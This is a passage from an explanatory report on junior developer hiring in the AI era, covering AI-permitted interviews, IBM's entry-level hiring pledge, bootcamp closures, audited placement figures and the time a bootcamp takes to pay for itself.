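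Employers outside software also say they value judgement. In an IBM survey (2026), 71% of human resources chiefs named the ability to supervise, check and override AI output as the most essential skill for their workforce, but only 29% of employees ranked judgement as important. The survey covers workers in general, and IBM sells AI products, so it is weak evidence about junior developers.

Tracy Camp, head of the Computing Research Association, told the Associated Press that experienced workers are more likely to have these skills, which puts beginners at a disadvantage. Nicholas Mattei, a computer science professor at Tulane University, said companies now want graduates who can start in something like a middle-management role, which he called "kind of crazy".

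### Interviews where candidates can use AI

Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed 24 people. Half let candidates use AI in technical interviews, and 14 had changed how they assess candidates because of AI. Only a third said their organisation had an official policy on the subject.

The most common change to interviews was to watch candidates use AI on a realistic task. One interviewer replaced whiteboard questions with pair programming, which lets the interviewer see how the candidate uses the tools. Another asks candidates to fix a bug, add a feature to existing code or review someone else's code. Some interviewers now pay less attention to routine coding and more to system design, and others ask what candidates know about AI itself.

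Suppose an interviewer gives a candidate the dental clinics' booking website and a coding agent, and asks for online cancellation. The agent produces a working button within minutes. The interviewer watches whether the candidate tests if one patient can cancel another's appointment, then asks why the code checks the time on the server and not in the browser. A candidate who accepts the agent's first answer would do badly even if every button worked.

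Interviewers who allow AI mostly argue that people will use it on the job anyway. Those who forbid it want to see what a candidate can do unaided, and one said that people without basic skills can't build good software with AI alone. Half of employers strongly preferred candidates who could demonstrate AI skills, while a third had no preference.

Only 27% of the interviewers were very or extremely confident that they could tell real skill from AI-assisted work, and 36% had little or no confidence. One described candidates who used AI to prepare very well for the interview but turned out to be weaker at the job. These percentages are rough because the group was small, with 27% representing about six people. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and most participants worked at technology companies.

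These changes could help bootcamp graduates, but only those who get an interview. In Triplebyte's interviews, bootcamp graduates did at least as well as computer science graduates on practical programming but much worse on algorithms. Employers who can't judge skill reliably might also rely more on degrees, previous jobs and personal recommendations, which would hurt people changing careers. The survey didn't cover whether employers have done this.

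### IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring

Several large firms have been cutting jobs as they spend more on AI. The Associated Press gives Amazon as an example, though its report doesn't include the number of junior developers affected. The South Korean start-up founder described earlier had let many junior engineers go and seen no drop in productivity.

In February 2026, IBM's human resources chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. LaMoreaux said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to create different ones (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that IBM's junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

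LaMoreaux's reason was to maintain the supply of future senior staff. According to IBM's account, "the well simply dries up" in three to five years without entry-level hires. This is the training problem described earlier.

It isn't possible to tell whether IBM has carried out its plan to triple entry-level hiring. IBM declined to give hiring figures when it announced the plan, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. In June, Fortune (2026) repeated the promise, again without hiring figures, and IBM doesn't seem to have published any since. Tripling could mean going from 100 recruits to 300 or from 2,000 to 6,000, and the increase would look larger if the previous year had been unusually weak.

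Even if IBM keeps its promise, the effect on the job market will probably be small. The plan covers consulting, infrastructure and marketing as well as software. Suppose it raises entry-level hiring from 1,000 people to 3,000, and a third of the extra recruits are developers. That would add about 670 developer jobs, equal to 0.6% of the roughly 113,000 software engineers American companies hired in the year to April 2026.

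### Engineers, foresters and other new employers

Universities told the Associated Press that most of their computing graduates eventually find jobs, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help working out what to do with AI. Jack Zemke, a Tulane graduate, sent out hundreds of applications without success. He then showed an AI search tool from a group project at a conference, where an employee of a civil engineering firm approached him. He worked at the firm for a year before moving to an AI start-up. Georgia Tech's computing college has been inviting a wider range of industries to its job fairs and has received a call from a forestry company.

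This fits the weak growth in openings at technology companies described earlier. But it is based on a few people's accounts, and the universities have an interest in saying that their graduates find work. The report gives no count of these jobs or of how many involve building software.

Such employers might suit career changers. For example, someone who worked in construction before a bootcamp already knows what a civil engineering firm does. But these firms may have no senior developer to catch a beginner's mistakes, and the physiotherapist's website shows what can go wrong when nobody checks who may read which record. Smaller firms are also harder for foreign graduates to join, because many have no staff who have dealt with work visas.

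### Why bootcamps have been closing

Bootcamps were closing long before AI could write much code. Two well-known American schools, Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard, announced their closures within about a week of each other in 2017, according to Fortune (2017). Dev Bootcamp's enrolment was still growing, but it couldn't find a business model that covered the cost of its campuses. The Iron Yard had taught in 22 cities.

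The latest closures began when hiring fell. OPB (2023) reported that Alchemy Code Lab in Portland, Oregon, closed in early 2023 because of falling enrolment and the downturn in the technology industry. ChatGPT had been out for only about two months, so it can hardly have been the main cause. Ads for coding jobs in Oregon had already fallen 22% in a year.

Schools that closed later were more likely to mention AI. Southern New Hampshire University ended its bootcamp in 2023, citing cheap competition and AI tools (Hakia, *The Bootcamp Shakeout*). Momentum, a North Carolina school that had placed 400 graduates at 120 companies over six years, gave AI as one reason for closing in 2024 (Axios, *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI*, 2024). When 2U gave up its bootcamps, Hakia quotes its chief executive as saying that long, intensive training "no longer aligns with what the market wants and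 needs". 2U's debts may also have contributed to the decision.

Launch Academy in Boston shows how quickly a school's job placement rate could collapse. In one early group of 30 graduates, 96.7% found jobs in the field within 180 days, according to Course Report's *Launch Academy is closed*. The National CIO Review's *The Shifting Sands of the Tech Job Market for Aspiring Programmers* reports that the rate had dropped below 60% by the time the school stopped taking students in 2024. The pause was meant to be temporary, but Course Report now lists the school as closed. Its founder, Dan Pickett, told IT Brew (2024) that the industry's troubles began around 2016, when new companies cared mainly about filling seats.

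A coding school in Tennessee is now short of students. Nashville Software School (2026) reports that it planned three full-time software classes for 2026 and received barely enough applications for one. It also planned three full-time data analytics classes and received too few applications for any of them. After the school cut the full-time software class, most of those applicants joined a part-time one. It will try full-time classes once more in January 2027 and pause them if too few people enrol.

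Part-time classes have held up better, with both planned web development classes going ahead. Applicants told the school they couldn't risk giving up their income. The school blames weak junior hiring and economic uncertainty, and says generative AI has added to the uncertainty. It also asks for donations in the announcement, which gives it a reason to stress outside causes, but the enrolment figures are specific and unflattering.

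A bootcamp closure can leave students with debt and little to show for it. Butrymowicz (2026), in *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt*, investigated a cybersecurity programme that carried the names of respected colleges and shut down abruptly. A university's name on a course therefore does not guarantee that the university runs it or that it will last.

### The latest audited results

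The most recent audited figures come from Codesmith, a selective American bootcamp that reports through the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR). CIRR sets common definitions for placement rates and requires outside accountants to check the figures. Codesmith's *Against the Odds* (2025) reports that 70.1% of its full-time graduates in 2023 had jobs in the field within 12 months.

A year earlier, Codesmith had also reported 70.1%, but for jobs found within six months. Comparing only the percentages would hide the fact that the later graduates took up to twice as long to find jobs.

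| Share with a job in the field after 12 months | 2022 graduates | 2023 graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time course | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Part-time course | 80.2% | 60.0% |

The part-time figure makes finding work look harder than it was, because 23.5% of part-time graduates in 2023 weren't looking for a new job in the field. Excluding them would raise the rate to about 78%. The same adjustment would also raise the 2022 figure, by an unknown amount.

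The six-month rate probably fell much further. A co-founder of a rival company, who posts on Reddit as michaelnovati, puts it at about 43% for 2023 graduates. This is a competitor's summary, so it calls for caution, but the figure is plausible if many graduates took six to twelve months to find work. Codesmith describes one graduate who sent more than 1,000 applications over a year before getting a contract job at Meta.

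Even Codesmith's audited figures are incomplete. Only 55.8% of its full-time graduates reported their jobs and pay to the school, which looked for the rest on LinkedIn. The median salary of $110,000 could be too high if graduates with better jobs were more likely to reply. Codesmith also selects its students, many of whom had relevant experience, so its results are weak evidence about the average bootcamp.

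Audited results for later graduates are hard to find. In February 2026, Codesmith's *Outcomes that transform lives* still presented the 2023–24 figures as its audited results. For August 2024 to January 2025, it reported 102 accepted job offers with an average base salary of $110,000, but not how many graduates were looking for jobs. CIRR's website listed only three schools in 2025, with "TBD" in place of their employment rates.

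Other schools publish figures under their own rules. Code Platoon, which teaches veterans and military families, says 61% of its 2024 graduates had technology jobs within six months and 72% within a year. The employment rate in TripleTen's *Outcomes Report 2025* excludes jobless graduates who don't qualify for its money-back guarantee. If 50 of 100 graduates have jobs and only 10 of the others qualify, that method gives a rate of 83%, not 50%.

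Some reporting rules make a school's placement figures look worse. Tennessee requires schools to report placements in early October for everyone who graduated by the end of June, according to Nashville Software School's *Community Impact Report 2024*. People who finish in May or June therefore have only about three or four months to find work before the count. The school also says job searches now take longer than at any time since it opened in 2012.

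### Shorter courses, longer courses and training for one employer

Surviving providers have changed their courses in different ways. 2U and General Assembly have turned to shorter courses, which suit people who already have jobs and want to add a skill. Codesmith has added AI and machine learning to its main programme and also runs a much longer course for beginners. Codesmith says eligible New Yorkers can study full-time for 42 weeks without paying tuition.

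At 40 hours a week, that comes to 1,680 hours, four times as many as in General Assembly's old bootcamp. The totals may count private study differently, but a course this long leaves much more time for debugging, testing and theory. A full-time student also has to go without a normal income for most of a year.

Others train people for a particular employer. App Academy said it would send some bootcamp graduates to short courses that are designed with companies and lead directly to jobs there. Universities are trying something similar. Georgia Tech asked AT&T what it needed, then trained students for a month before they started internships at the company. The university plans to expand the scheme under the name "Bootcamp to Industry", the Associated Press reports.

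Links like these seemed to help people in Haiti, in the Netherlands and at LaunchCode. But a month of training on top of a computer science degree suggests that even university graduates need some preparation for a specific workplace, not that the training can replace the degree.

### Fewer computer science students

University students are turning away from computing as well. The number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering in the United States tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, according to the Associated Press. Enrolment began to fall in 2025, and by spring 2026 it was down 8.4% at four-year institutions.

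Weak entry-level hiring, which the Associated Press gives as the reason for the drop in enrollment, is probably only part of the explanation. Many foreign students have enrolled in computing, and American immigration policy has made it harder for them to stay and work. The drop won't help this year's bootcamp graduates much, because most students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will finish around 2030. For now, beginners still have to compete with the large classes that enrolled during the boom.

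### How long a bootcamp takes to pay for itself

A bootcamp has paid for itself once the extra income it produces equals what it cost. For an average student,

years to recover the cost = (tuition + forgone pay) / (added chance of a developer job × yearly pay gain)

The added chance is lower than the placement rate if some students would have got developer jobs anyway.

Metana, a bootcamp provider, reports that bootcamp graduates earn an average of $70,698 in their first job, 51% more than they earned before. That implies earlier pay of about $46,800 and a gain of about $23,900 a year. Tuition averages $14,214 in Eggleston's survey. A part-time student who keeps working gives up no pay, but a full-time student who spends 14 weeks on the course and 13 weeks looking for work gives up about $24,300 on top of tuition, assuming pay of $900 a week.

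| Assumption | Average gain per year | Part-time: years to recover tuition | Full-time: years to recover tuition and lost pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every student gets a developer job, and none would have otherwise | $23,900 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| The course adds 50 points to the chance | $11,950 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| The course adds 18 points | $4,300 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| LaunchCode's estimated gain | $3,375 | 4.2 | 11.4 |

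The 18 points are a rough estimate of the effect of attending a bootcamp in the Argentine and Colombian trial, which predates coding agents. LaunchCode's $3,375 is the estimated average gain for people who finished only the course. That average includes both people who got technology jobs and people who didn't, so it needs no further adjustment for the chance of getting one.

LaunchCode is free and part-time, so its students have no tuition to recover. The 4.2-year figure illustrates how long someone paying a typical American price would take to recover it with a gain of that size. The gain was measured four years after the course began, so recovery would take longer if gains were smaller in earlier years.

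Metana estimates that students break even in months 15 to 19, but the advertised pay rise is a poor guide to how much a course increases pay. It is the difference between graduates' pay before and after the course, and some of them would have found better-paid work without a bootcamp. The table also leaves out tax, loan interest and later pay rises. Interest would lengthen the payback time, while fast-growing pay would shorten it.

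In this calculation, halving the added chance of a job doubles the payback time. Weak hiring is therefore especially risky for full-time students, who start with almost three times as much to recover. A link to an employer could shorten the payback time considerably. People who also finished a LaunchCode apprenticeship gained an estimated $6,710 a year. At that rate, a part-time student would recover the same tuition in about two years, although part of the gain probably reflects which people the firms chose.
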